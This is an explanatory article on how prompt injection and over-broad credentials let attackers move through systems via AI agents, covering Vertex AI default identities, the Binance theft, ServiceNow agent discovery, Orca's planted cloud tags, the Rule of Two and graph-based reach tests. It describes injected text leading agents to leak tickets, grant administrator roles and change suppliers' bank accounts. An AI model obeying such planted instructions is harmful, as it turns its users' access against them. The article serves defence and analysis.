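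Mitiga also doesn't explain why a pipeline's key was on a developer's laptop. It advises companies to keep cloud credentials off such machines, to replace permanent keys with short-lived ones, and to open outside code only in a disposable virtual machine or an isolated account. The disposable machine would have helped most here, because the agent would have found nothing worth sending even if it had followed every hidden instruction.

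### The default identity of a hosted agent

Customers of Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building AI systems, can write an agent and have Google run it on a service called Agent Engine. The agent needs an identity to call other Google services, and Google supplies a default one, a service account that it creates and manages. *Double Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, examined how much that default identity could reach.

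Unit 42's researchers wrote a hostile agent in a controlled environment and deployed it, rather than injecting an honest one. They gave it a tool that revealed the credentials of the identity it ran under. With those credentials, they could list and read every storage bucket (a container for stored files) in the customer's project. The permissions that Unit 42 highlights allowed reading, not changing or deleting, but a project's buckets can hold backups, customer records and files unrelated to the agent.

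The same credentials gave the researchers access to parts of Google's own infrastructure. They downloaded private software images that form the core of the service and found the names of others they hadn't known about. They also read deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted their agent. In those files they found a reference to a restricted internal bucket, which they tried but failed to open.

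A harmless agent on the same service would have run under the same identity, but an injection could have used that identity only through the agent's tools. If an agent can only convert currencies, a planted instruction has no obvious way to make it read a storage bucket. An agent that can run arbitrary code is closer to the researchers' hostile agent. Unit 42 did not test either case. It describes a real attacker getting in through a ready-made agent that developers download and deploy without knowing it is hostile. The study is therefore a good measure of how far an attack could reach, but it does not measure how often an injection would get that far.

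A customer who accepted the default settings gave an agent read access to the whole project's storage without making any decision about storage. In GitLost, by contrast, an owner had to add a token that covered other repositories.

### Two checks on a Google token

A Google token gives access to a service only if two separate settings allow it. The identity must have permission, and the token must carry a scope, which is a label for the kinds of service the token may call. In set notation,

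usable access = P(identity) ∩ S(token),

where P(identity) is everything the identity's permissions allow and S(token) is everything the token's scopes cover.

Unit 42 found that the scopes on Agent Engine were very wide, extending to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and that customers could not edit them. The researchers still could not read anyone's mail, but only because the identity had no permissions there by default. If an administrator later granted the identity access to a company's documents for a good reason, no narrower scope would limit the effects of a mistake.

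In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) describe two ways a user with few rights on Vertex AI could take over one of Google's managed identities. The researchers work for XM Cyber, which sells tools for finding such attack paths. In one of the two, which involved Agent Engine, a user allowed to update a deployed agent could put their own code into one of its tools and obtain the default identity's credentials. Those credentials gave the user access to storage buckets and to the agents' chat sessions and stored memories.

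The other way involved Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads large computing jobs over many machines. A user with the read-only Viewer role could open a session with full administrative rights on the main machine of a group and take that machine's token, which allowed reading and writing in storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The identity behind the token also had permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, but when Shparaga and Hasson tested this, the token's narrow scopes blocked it.

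In each study, one of the two settings was too broad, while the other still limited access. An owner who reviews only the permissions or only the scopes will misjudge what a token can access.

XM Cyber's attacker, like Unit 42's, was a person who could change code or open a session, and no injection took place. Shparaga and Hasson call the Agent Engine route a confused deputy attack. It differs from Hardy's compiler example because the user takes the credential instead of persuading a program to use it.

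Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account, which they can give far fewer permissions. Unit 42 says Google has since changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work.

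The worst possibility was that a stolen identity might alter the software images Google uses in production and so affect other customers. Google confirmed that controls nobody can override prevent this, and Unit 42 accepts that they block such an attack by design. The demonstrated attack reached one customer's storage and some of Google's private files, but not other customers' agents.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

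In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. In an initial report on 3 November, Binance said one of its own AI tools was central to the attack, but very little information about the tool is public.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) relays Binance's account of an attack that began in June. Engineer A, who ran systems for the exchange's wallets, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what work Engineer A and colleagues did. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer, Engineer B, to download a job assignment onto a work computer, and malicious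 code in the assignment ran during setup.

On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer to get into the internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of Engineer A and a third colleague, Engineer C. On Engineer A's computer they found a token that let them deploy containers (packaged programs). Nine days later they logged in to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's credentials to deploy a container, and started the script that began the theft. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent 233 million units of the currency XRP.

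Stopping the attackers took far longer. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and Binance had to build new procedures during the theft to revoke the attackers' authorisations.

Binance has not published what kind of tool this was, what access it had, or how the attackers used it to reach the other two computers. Several explanations fit the report. The tool may have been an agent that could act on colleagues' machines and did what the attackers asked because the request appeared to come from Engineer B. It may have stored credentials that the attackers copied. Or it may have been a shared service that the attackers used to deliver malicious code, in which case its language model played no part. Each would need a different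 fix, and only the first involves a manipulated agent. Even then, the attackers could have typed instructions to the tool directly as Engineer B, without planting text for it to find.

Binance's later statements suggest that permissions were a factor. Muncaster reports that the company rebuilt the tool and its access controls. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026), co-chief executive Yi He said on 28 November that the company had loosened some permissions during that year's AI push. Staff would now get only the information their jobs require, and three outside security companies would carry out audits. EconoTimes does not connect the loosened permissions to the tool.

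InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) relays a Yahoo Finance report in which Yi He said the theft might be linked to overly broad access that Binance granted while introducing its internal AI tools. It adds that nobody has yet established the final technical cause. The account is third-hand, and its headline states the link more firmly than its text does. It treats excessive permissions as the leading explanation but doesn't show which permissions they were.

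Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the tool was new. The other steps were familiar: a tampered download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. In his view, people have spent years asking what attackers can do with AI but have hardly considered how attackers can use the AI that their victims already run.

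Binance's published sequence supports Segal on the familiar steps. His claim of novelty is harder to assess without knowing exactly what the tool did, since attackers have long used shared internal software to get from one employee to the next, and a tool that only happened to contain a model would add little to that. Whether or not it was new, the tool was important because it provided the lateral movement from an engineer the attackers had already compromised to two who worked on the wallets. It is not publicly known whether they had another way to reach those two.

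Segal's advice is close to Mitiga's: engineers should run code from strangers in a disposable virtual machine, never on a work computer. He adds that an employee who suspects an interview was fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal has no evidence that anyone at Binance kept quiet for this reason, and his company has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells a product that monitors video calls for suspicious activity. But the incentive he describes is real. The developer in Mitiga's case would have had it too, and a stolen long-lived key keeps working while the employee stays silent.

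### SSH keys and the route between servers

The online shop's operations agent has an SSH key and a cloud role. An SSH key has two halves. The owner keeps the private half and copies the public half to every server that should accept the key. At login, the caller proves it has the private half without sending it, and the server checks only its own list of accepted keys.

The same key can work on many servers. Companies often build their servers from a common template, and if the template contains the agent's public key, every server built from it will accept the agent. If the shop has forty web servers built this way, a single planted support ticket could affect all forty, even if the owner thinks of the key as just a way for the agent to restart the checkout server. Unlike SSH certificates, ordinary keys also have no expiry date, so an old key works on each server until somebody removes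 its public half.

The servers also hold credentials. The shop's backup server might have an SSH key for the database server, because it copies the data every night. If the agent can log in to the backup server with enough rights to use that key, it can reach the database server, although nobody gave it access there. A server in the cloud may also have an attached identity like the ones on Vertex AI, so an agent that logs in over SSH can use that identity to get into the cloud account. A list of the agent's own credentials therefore leaves out some of the systems it can reach.

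The chain can stop if the key logs in to an account with few rights, a firewall blocks connections between servers, or the server restricts the key to one fixed command. The shop would have to check each server to know which of these applied, since two machines that accept the same key can give it quite different permissions.

An attacker can use a stolen cloud key from outside the company's network, because the cloud provider's interface is on the public internet. A stolen SSH key may be useless from there, because firewalls often block outside SSH connections to the company's servers. The operations agent is already inside the network, so for an attacker who wants to reach those servers, steering the agent can be more useful than stealing its key.

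On a developer's laptop, a helper program often keeps the private keys in memory and completes logins for other programs, which can include a coding agent. (The helper is called an SSH agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.)

No well-documented public case seems to exist of a manipulated agent moving from server to server over SSH. Mitiga reports that its agent collected cloud credentials and read Kubernetes settings, but mentions no SSH logins. Binance's attackers moved from one computer to others, but the company has not said how they connected. The reasons to take the SSH route seriously are how SSH works and its long use by human intruders.

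The compromise of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, comes closest to an example of a manipulated agent helping attackers get from one machine into cloud accounts. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx that searched developers' machines for credentials, including SSH keys. The malware also instructed AI coding tools it found there to help with the search, then posted the results in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. However, the attackers were already running code on each machine before any AI tool was involved. The best-known later damage came through stolen GitHub tokens, which the attackers used to make private repositories public.

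## How can an injection pass from one agent to another without a stolen credential?

The Nx attackers used stolen tokens, but an attacker may not need them if a company's agents can give each other work. One agent reads planted text and asks a second agent to do something, and the second agent does it with its own tools and access. Each agent works as its owner set it up, and neither gives the other a credential.

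Suppose the online shop splits its operations agent in two for safety. A triage agent reads customers' tickets and can only write summaries and pass on requests. A maintenance agent never reads tickets, and only it has the SSH key and the cloud role. If text planted in a ticket leads the triage agent to request a copy of some customer records, the request reaches the maintenance agent in the same form and through the same channel as every genuine one. Nothing in it shows that a stranger's ticket caused it. The split keeps the credentials away from the agent that reads tickets, but the author of a ticket can still influence how the maintenance agent uses them.

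*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) attributes the spread of injections between agents to implicit trust, where agents may accept messages from other agents without checking whether the sender had the authority to make the request. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with a home assistant. A search agent that had no access to the front-door lock got the smart-lock agent to open it. The search agent was malicious in the first version, but the researchers found that planted text in search results could make a benign one do the same.

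*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had only authorised reading. The finance agent makes the payment, and the payment service receives a valid credential but no record of the user's restriction.

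Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, reports that the security specialist Anas Mohiuddin calls a similar route "protocol pivoting". The attacker enters through one protocol and uses trust between components to reach tools available only through another. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested attackers who controlled some of the text a group of agents processed but none of the agents. Injections passed in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. The rate depends on the agents and attacks tested, but it is high enough that an owner shouldn't treat a message as safe just because it came from inside the system.

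### Agent discovery at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT faults, staff requests and similar work. Its Now Assist product includes agents that can find each other and share a task, a feature called agent discovery. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security for business software, published an attack on this feature by its researcher Aaron Costello. He called it second-order prompt injection. Text that one person stores in a record redirects an agent working for someone else, and that agent enlists other agents to carry out the instructions.

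Discovery relies on two background components, one that manages the task and delegates parts of it, and one that searches for an agent suited to each part. Costello found that ServiceNow's default settings made many agents available to this search.

| Setting | Default in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Both models on offer supported discovery | Agents could look for help |
| Team | Agents published to the same chat channel joined one team | Agents in the channel could call on each other |
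| Visibility | Every published agent was discoverable | The search could select any of them |
| Permissions | Agents ran as the user who started the task | An administrator's task ran with an administrator's access |

For the test, Costello put several agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One of ServiceNow's ready-made agents had to read incident tickets to categorise them. Another could read, create and update records. Acting as a user who could create tickets but couldn't read other people's, Costello planted text in a new ticket's description. When the administrator ran the first agent on that ticket, it brought in the second, and the contents of a ticket the user had no right to open ended up in the user's own ticket.

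ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to email the contents of records outside the system. He ran these tests on a system he had set up himself, and MIT's AI Agent Index lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

The second agent is easy to picture as the one with more permissions. In fact both ran with the administrator's permissions, and the second agent mattered because it had tools that the first one lacked. Roughly,

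reach of a team = P(user) ∩ (T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ),

where P(user) is everything the user who started the task may do, and each T is everything one agent's tools can do. Anyone who reviewed the ticket agent alone would have counted only T₁. Discovery added the tools of every other agent in the channel, and publishing one more agent could extend the reach of all the existing ones.

### Why ServiceNow called it intended

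ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company planned no other changes. Costello agreed that there was no software fault to repair, and he told The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI".

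ServiceNow's position makes sense if the permissions that matter are those of the user who starts a task. The administrator was allowed to read both tickets and update records, and customers could change every setting involved. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) similarly defines an agent as a confused deputy when it reaches something that it is allowed to access but the user who started the task is not. Costello's test does not meet that definition, because the administrator had access to everything the agents touched.

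*Conflux* (2026) has a broader test. An action a escalates privilege if

there is some u in I(a) such that u may not perform a,

where I(a) is the set of everyone whose input influenced the action. The author of the planted ticket belongs in that set and was not allowed to read the other ticket, so the action fails. This definition fits the harm better, since the person who gained from the action was the ticket's author. It also shows why ServiceNow's access rules let the attack through: they checked the administrator, who had asked for something harmless, and never considered the author.

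Changing only the documentation protects only customers who read it and act on it. AppOmni says that administrators often didn't realise their agents had been grouped together, so they would have had little reason to check. Safer defaults would have protected them too, but would have broken workflows for customers who relied on discovery. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has its own interest in the matter.

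ServiceNow did patch a different flaw that AppOmni found in the same platform, but that patch was unrelated to agent discovery. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* describes a flaw that let someone without an account impersonate a legitimate user. ServiceNow fixed it on most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025 and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before then.

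By April 2026, ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026) listed role masking as a control, which restricts the roles an agent can use while it runs a tool. This shrinks P(user) in the formula above, so an agent working for an administrator can have less than the administrator's full access.

### Orca's labels on cloud machines

An injection can also spread through data that systems share, without one agent messaging another. Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software, published a demonstration in February 2026. In its scenario, attackers break into a small program that tracks a company's cloud costs. They find no way to move further through the network, and the program's cloud role lets them do little except edit tags, which are labels that record details such as which team owns a machine. They write instructions into a tag and wait for the security team's AI assistant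 to read it.

Orca tested the last part with Prowler, an open-source tool that checks cloud accounts for security problems and includes an assistant that answers questions about the results. The researchers installed their own copy, gave it read access to virtual machines in a demo account, and put instructions in one machine's tag. When they used the assistant after a scan, the planted text changed how it spoke in one test, made it list its tools in the next, and then made it run one, which looked up a harmless list.

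Orca's researchers edited the tags with their own access, so their test starts after the break-in that the scenario describes. They stole and damaged nothing. Schneider goes somewhat further than this evidence in saying that the assistant was coerced into using tools beyond its intended scope, since the only tool it ran was a lookup it already had. Orca says that making an agent print text is not frightening, and that the danger begins when an agent can send email, change code or make payments. It also warns that a tag could get an assistant to recommend a malicious link, and that a security engineer who trusted the assistant would follow it.

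Orca's second example involves Open Mercato, a framework for building sales and business-management software. A customer hides instructions in the comments on an order, and an employee later asks the assistant to summarise recent orders. Orca labels this an attack hypothesis, so it is weaker evidence than the Prowler test.

The Prowler test does show that permission to edit a label can be more dangerous than it looks. A reviewer would normally rate that permission as nearly harmless, which would be correct if no agent read the labels.

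### Is this a new kind of lateral movement?

Like Schneider, Orca argues that AI adds a third dimension to lateral movement. It repeated the claim in its *2026 State of AI Security Report* (July 2026).

The best case for a new category is that a company that maps only its network and its credentials will miss the paths created by what its agents read. In Orca's scenario, the injection could still spread if the company had divided its network properly and given the cost-tracking program a very narrow role. A network review would find no path from that program to the security assistant, and an identity review would find no credential that opened one. The path exists only because the assistant reads something that the program can write. Schneider therefore advises owners to list what each agent reads alongside what it can change, and to look for agents that connect an untrusted source to a privileged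 system.

The case against starts with the breadth of the existing category. ATT&CK, the catalogue of intruders' methods kept by the non-profit MITRE, already counts the use of legitimate credentials with a system's own tools as lateral movement. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's copy of the list also includes "Taint Shared Content", in which an intruder puts something harmful where other people or systems will open it. A poisoned tag is similar. When MITRE extended its work to attacks on AI systems, it kept lateral movement as a single category, and its *Lateral Movement* entry describes agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary users.

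Schneider also calls the movement through an agent a confused-deputy attack, so the dispute is partly about labels. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". David C thinks nobody can fully fix a model's failure to separate instructions from data, whereas a programmer could fix Hardy's compiler.

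Surapani and colleagues add other differences from 1988. A model's decisions are partly random, and the authority behind an action may be spread over a user, an operator and several agents. *Silent Egress* (2026) also describes a different kind of confusion. The classic deputy is unclear about whom it is serving, while an agent may serve the right person and still misjudge what that person wanted, as the ticket agent did for its administrator.

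These differences make the deputy harder to protect, but the attack is still a confused deputy attack. ServiceNow's case involved two deputies instead of one, and each was tricked into misusing its authority. The older name, "confused deputy", is also more useful for choosing a defence, because it reminds defenders to consider whose authority an action should use, whereas "AI layer" mostly helps them know where to look. Orca's first recommendation, least privilege for agents, follows from either description.

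### Supervised execution and separate teams

AppOmni recommends supervised execution for tools that can change records or send email, so that a person must approve each use. Costello's attack worked only because the tools ran without approval. A separate setting can make supervised tools run without approval, but ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) confirms that this setting is off by default.

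Approval puts a person between the attacker's influence over the agent and the result. It takes that person's time and, like Claude Desktop's confirmations, works only while the person is attentive. Surapani and colleagues add that simply asking whether to allow an action gives people little to judge by. In Costello's test, the administrator might have seen a request to update the ticket an agent was working on, which would look ordinary. A request that also showed where the new text came from would have been much easier to refuse. Surapani and colleagues suggest showing the sources that influenced an action and asking for approval only on decisions that matter.

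ServiceNow's technology chief, Pat Casey, has since argued for human approval of high-stakes actions too. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company's own testers had persuaded an agent built for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries.

Separating agents into teams limits the spread even when nobody is monitoring them. If the ticket agent's team contains no agent that can update records, discovery cannot find one, and T₁ ∪ T₂ shrinks back to T₁. AppOmni notes that some risk remains, since an injection can still use the capabilities of agents within the team. Separation also removes the convenience that discovery was meant to provide. A fault that needs both a ticket reader and a record editor now needs a person to pass the work between them, or an approved workflow that someone has to design and maintain. Administrators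 can instead turn discovery off in ServiceNow's chat assistant, but the assistant then answers questions without using any agents.

Orca suggests hiding outsiders' free text from the model and restoring it only in the final response. This would work well for Prowler's assistant, which can report most security problems without reading the text in labels, but poorly for a ticket agent, which has to read free text to do its job.

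David C reports a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. In Costello's test, the agents would have lost access to the other ticket as soon as they read the planted one, whichever team they belonged to. But the rule can block legitimate work. *Conflux* describes an agent working for Ava that also receives text from Ben, who lacks permission for the action Ava wants. If the agent reads Ben's text first, it can no longer take that action for her. It could finish Ava's task before reading anything from Ben, but a ticket agent can't do this, because it has to read the ticket to find out what the task is.

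## Can one work out in advance how far an injection could reach?

Every part of the path in Costello's ServiceNow test was visible in the system's settings before he planted a ticket. An administrator who knew which agents read tickets, and which other agents they could call, could have traced the path on paper.

Doing this systematically is a graph problem. Each agent is a node, and an edge runs from agent x to agent y when x can write something that y reads, such as a message, a ticket, a shared file or a label on a cloud machine. An injection enters at any agent that reads outsiders' text and can follow the edges from there. Its reach is everything that the agents along the way can do:

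reach = the union of F(a) over every agent a in R(U),

where R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can get to and F(a) is the set of functions that agent a can call.

This counts more than the usual method. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, graph methods define an action's impact as all the resources that one identity can access in a permissions graph. That count would not have shown the danger in Orca's scenario, where the cost-tracking program could change almost nothing except labels, which a more powerful assistant then read.

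The result is an upper bound. An edge means that text can pass, not that the next model will obey it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An owner often needs to know only whether a dangerous combination of capabilities exists. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the combination behind the GitHub MCP attack: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one prevents an attacker from stealing data through the agent. Willison adds that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, and that no single supplier can protect them from the resulting combination.

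Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions.

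Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming email, searches a user's old messages and sends replies. The owner could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person approve each draft. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. He later added an objection to the post: Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, but an agent with only those two could still follow instructions in a stranger's text and delete files.

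The rule applies only within a single session, which leaves another gap. Suppose an agent reads web pages in the morning, with no access to private data, and saves a note to its memory. In the afternoon it handles payroll with the note loaded. Each session satisfies the rule, yet text from a web page has reached an agent that can see salaries and pay people. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security vendor Sophos, sorts injections into four levels by how they persist and spread. Injections at the lowest level end with the session. The higher levels, in order, are injections that survive in memory, those that pass directly to another agent, and those that spread through shared state to any agent that reads it. A graph can represent memory too, if each kind of session is a separate node and the saved note is an edge between them.

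### Why components that pass alone can fail together

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for the ability to bring in outside text, read private data or send data over a network. It confirmed at least one of these abilities on 370 servers, but all three on only 2. Almost every server would therefore pass an inspection that checked each one separately for all three.

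But users connect several servers at once. The researchers built ten combinations of popular tools, nine of them spanning different servers, and tried to leak data through each one ten times with approvals switched off. Nine of the ten combinations leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. In a separate comparison of models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 resisted every attempt. The path for leaking data exists whichever model the user chooses, but the model strongly affects how often an injection succeeds.

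Security researchers knew long before language models that connecting two systems judged secure can produce an insecure one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites McCullough's demonstration of this and argues that the same is true of agents.

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, turns the Rule of Two into a test for a whole team. The test labels each function that an agent can call:

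- U if it returns untrusted input
- P if it returns private data
- C if it changes state or sends something out

An agent carries the labels of all its functions. R(U) contains every agent that carries U, plus every agent that text can get to from there along the edges. R(P) is the same for private data. The team fails if

some agent in R(U) ∩ R(P) carries C.

That agent can act, a stranger's text can influence it, and private data can reach it, even if it reads neither outsiders' text nor private records directly. A computer can find both sets quickly because the search visits each agent and edge only once per label.

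Private data can move along the edges without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (2026) ran 5 models on 147 controlled tasks and found that agents carried credentials from one system to another while faithfully doing their jobs, because the work involved reading from one system and writing to the next.

### A worked example with three agents

Suppose the online shop now has three agents with one label each. The ticket agent reads customers' tickets (U), the orders agent looks up their orders (P), and the service agent restarts servers and emails customers about faults (C). The ticket agent passes each complaint to the orders agent, which adds the order details and passes everything to the service agent, and no agent sends anything back.

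| Links | R(U) | R(P) | In both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket → orders → service | All three | Orders, service | Orders, service | Fails |
| Ticket → orders only | Ticket, orders | Orders | Orders | Passes |
| Ticket → orders, plus a file that the ticket agent writes and the service agent reads | All three | Orders | Orders | Passes |
| The same, but the orders agent also writes to the file | All three | Orders, service | Orders, service | Fails |

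With the original links, text in a ticket could lead the service agent to email a customer's order details to a stranger. Cutting the second link prevents this, but a person then has to tell the service agent which customers a fault has affected.

The third row shows the weakness that Willison pointed out. No private data reaches the service agent, so the team passes, but a ticket can still cause a server restart. Meta's wording would cover this case if the owner counted the servers as sensitive systems, but Alhindi's P covers only functions that return private data. An owner using Alhindi's test should therefore also check every agent in R(U) that carries C, even if no private data can reach it.

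In the fourth row, the file has replaced the link that the owner cut. If the owner forgot to include it, the calculation would give the answer in the second row and wrongly pass the team. (Writing to the file counts as C under Alhindi's labels, but this changes none of the results.)

### The accounts-payable team

Alhindi applied the test to a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. The design was already cautious, because only one agent could read suppliers' email and no single agent could both approve and make a payment.

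| Agent | What it can do | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read the inbox (U) | Passes | Passes |
| Invoice | Read company records (P), write to the ledger (C) | Passes | Fails |
| Coordinator | See the bank status (P), register payees, stop agents and write to the ledger (C) | Passes | Fails |
| Approval | Read company records (P), approve payments and write to the ledger (C) | Passes | Fails |
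| Payment | See the bank status (P), make payments and write to the ledger (C) | Passes | Fails |

Text from an email reaches the invoice agent in the email agent's replies, and passes from there to the coordinator. It reaches the approval and payment agents through the ledger, a shared record of who did what, where the invoice agent writes notes that the other two read. The four failures differ in seriousness. The invoice agent's only C is writing to the ledger, while the coordinator can change where the firm's money goes.

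To see whether a real injection would follow these paths, Alhindi put a malicious email in the mailbox with two honest invoices. The email appeared to come from a genuine supplier and contained a real invoice and a planted note targeting the supplier's bank details. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs. In 7 of the 40, the coordinator changed the supplier's account, and in one of those 7 it also replaced the accounts of the other two suppliers. No money went to the attacker, because each invoice had been approved before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

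Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program with no language model. It extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discarded the rest. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed.

Forty clean runs alone would be modest evidence, because a system with a true failure rate of 7% would still produce forty clean runs about 5% of the time (0.93⁴⁰). The better reason to trust the result is that no model read the email any more. That reason depends on the parser, whose output the test treats as safe because it contains only checked fields. If the parser let free text through in the supplier's name, that assumption would be false. The parser also can't detect a false invoice whose fields are all in order.

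The rates apply to very little outside the experiment, because Alhindi used one small model, gpt-4o-mini, one attack email and one team designed for the paper. A newer model might have failed to follow the note every time, but the test's result would have been the same, since it depends only on the labels and edges.

A parser suits invoices because the firm needs only a few fixed fields, but a support team that summarises customers' messages needs the text itself. For such cases, Alhindi suggests that the owner remove either the private data or the power to act from each agent exposed to the text, or cut the links between those agents, and then run the test again.

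### What the graph can leave out

Alhindi could list every link between the agents because the operating system blocks any link missing from its specification. Most companies have no such list, so somebody has to assemble the graph from the tokens, shared folders, network rules and program code that determine their agents' access.

Scanners can work out part of an injection's reach in advance. Invariant Labs (2025), by then part of Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis, which maps the possible sequences of tool calls and scores the dangerous ones. Snyk's *Agent Scan* finds MCP servers in an agent's configuration files, connects to them and collects their tool descriptions. This kind of scan depends on those descriptions being accurate.

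*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found that a tool's description did not match its code in 10% to 13% of cases. The paper's own method builds the graph from source code. Its example pairs a news tool that saves its access key in shared memory with a preferences tool that sends the contents of that memory to another service. Each looks harmless, and neither description mentions that the key leaves the system.

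Across 43 real agents, the method found 123 paths that could expose credentials or let an attacker run code. The researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists in the code, and they built working attacks for ten of the findings. The method also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, which only another AI agent checked. Owners would still have to decide which paths to fix first.

Reading the code also has limits. The method needs Python source, so it cannot analyze the inside of a remote service, and it does not cover programs that change themselves after deployment. Where it cannot resolve a piece of code, it records "unknown" instead of "safe". The same rule is sensible for a graph drawn by hand. A graph of Cline's pipeline based on the triage job's permissions would have omitted the shared build cache and therefore the path to the publishing tokens.

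Agents that start other agents cause a different problem, because they change the graph after the owner has checked it. Alhindi acknowledges that the test suits teams with fixed members and links, and that for other teams the analysis would have to follow each change. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes one way to do part of this for coding agents, using a ledger that records where the contents of each shared file came from, so that one agent cannot save a secret to disk for another to send out. The check before deployment then becomes a control that has to work continuously.

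Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and input, whether the agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Their proof uses an agent that first runs some other program, and starts the dangerous one only if the first program finishes. Predicting whether this agent will run the dangerous program therefore requires predicting whether the first one finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. If memory and running time are bounded, an algorithm can answer the question, but the computation is still intractable.

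The graph test avoids this difficulty because it is based on what an agent could do if it followed any instruction, rather than on what it will do. It therefore raises false alarms about paths that no injection would ever get through. For a fixed team with a complete graph, these false alarms are worth accepting, since a missed path is usually worse than an unnecessary warning.

### Measuring reach

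A pass or fail doesn't show which of two failing teams is worse. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines a "maximal blast radius" for each agent in a chain of delegation. The organisation gives every resource a weight between 0 and 1 and gives the session a budget. An agent's blast radius is then

{ r in the agent's scope : weight(r) ≤ budget remaining }.

If reading an order weighs 0.1 and restarting a server weighs 0.5, an agent with 0.4 left in its budget can read the order but can't restart the server. Muruaga proves that the set of actions an agent can take never grows when one agent delegates to another, because the second agent can't have a wider scope or a larger remaining budget than the first. The proof requires that each agent inherit what the previous one has spent, and that trusted software outside the model track the spending.

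The bound is loose if the chain starts with broad access. In Costello's test an administrator started the task, so the chain would have begun with an administrator's scope. Muruaga also assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions, but text planted in a ticket or a memory can take effect later, in someone else's session.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) separates an agent's direct radius, based on its own actions, from its effective radius, which also includes what it can do through other agents. In a worked example, one agent's score rises from 0.055 to 0.219 when its influence over other agents is included. The numbers are artificial, but an owner could use the ratio between the two scores to find agents that seem minor when judged only by their own actions but can do much more through others.

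For injections that copy themselves, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) borrows a method from the study of epidemics. It estimates how many new agents of each class one compromised agent will compromise before somebody removes it. In its example, which uses illustrative figures rather than field estimates, each networked agent compromises an average of 0.75 others of its own class, and each more isolated agent compromises 0.45. Both figures are below one, so the injection would die out within either class alone. But agents also compromise agents of the other class, and the spread grows if the product of the two cross-class rates exceeds (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45), or about 0.14. Rates of 0.4 in each direction would be enough.

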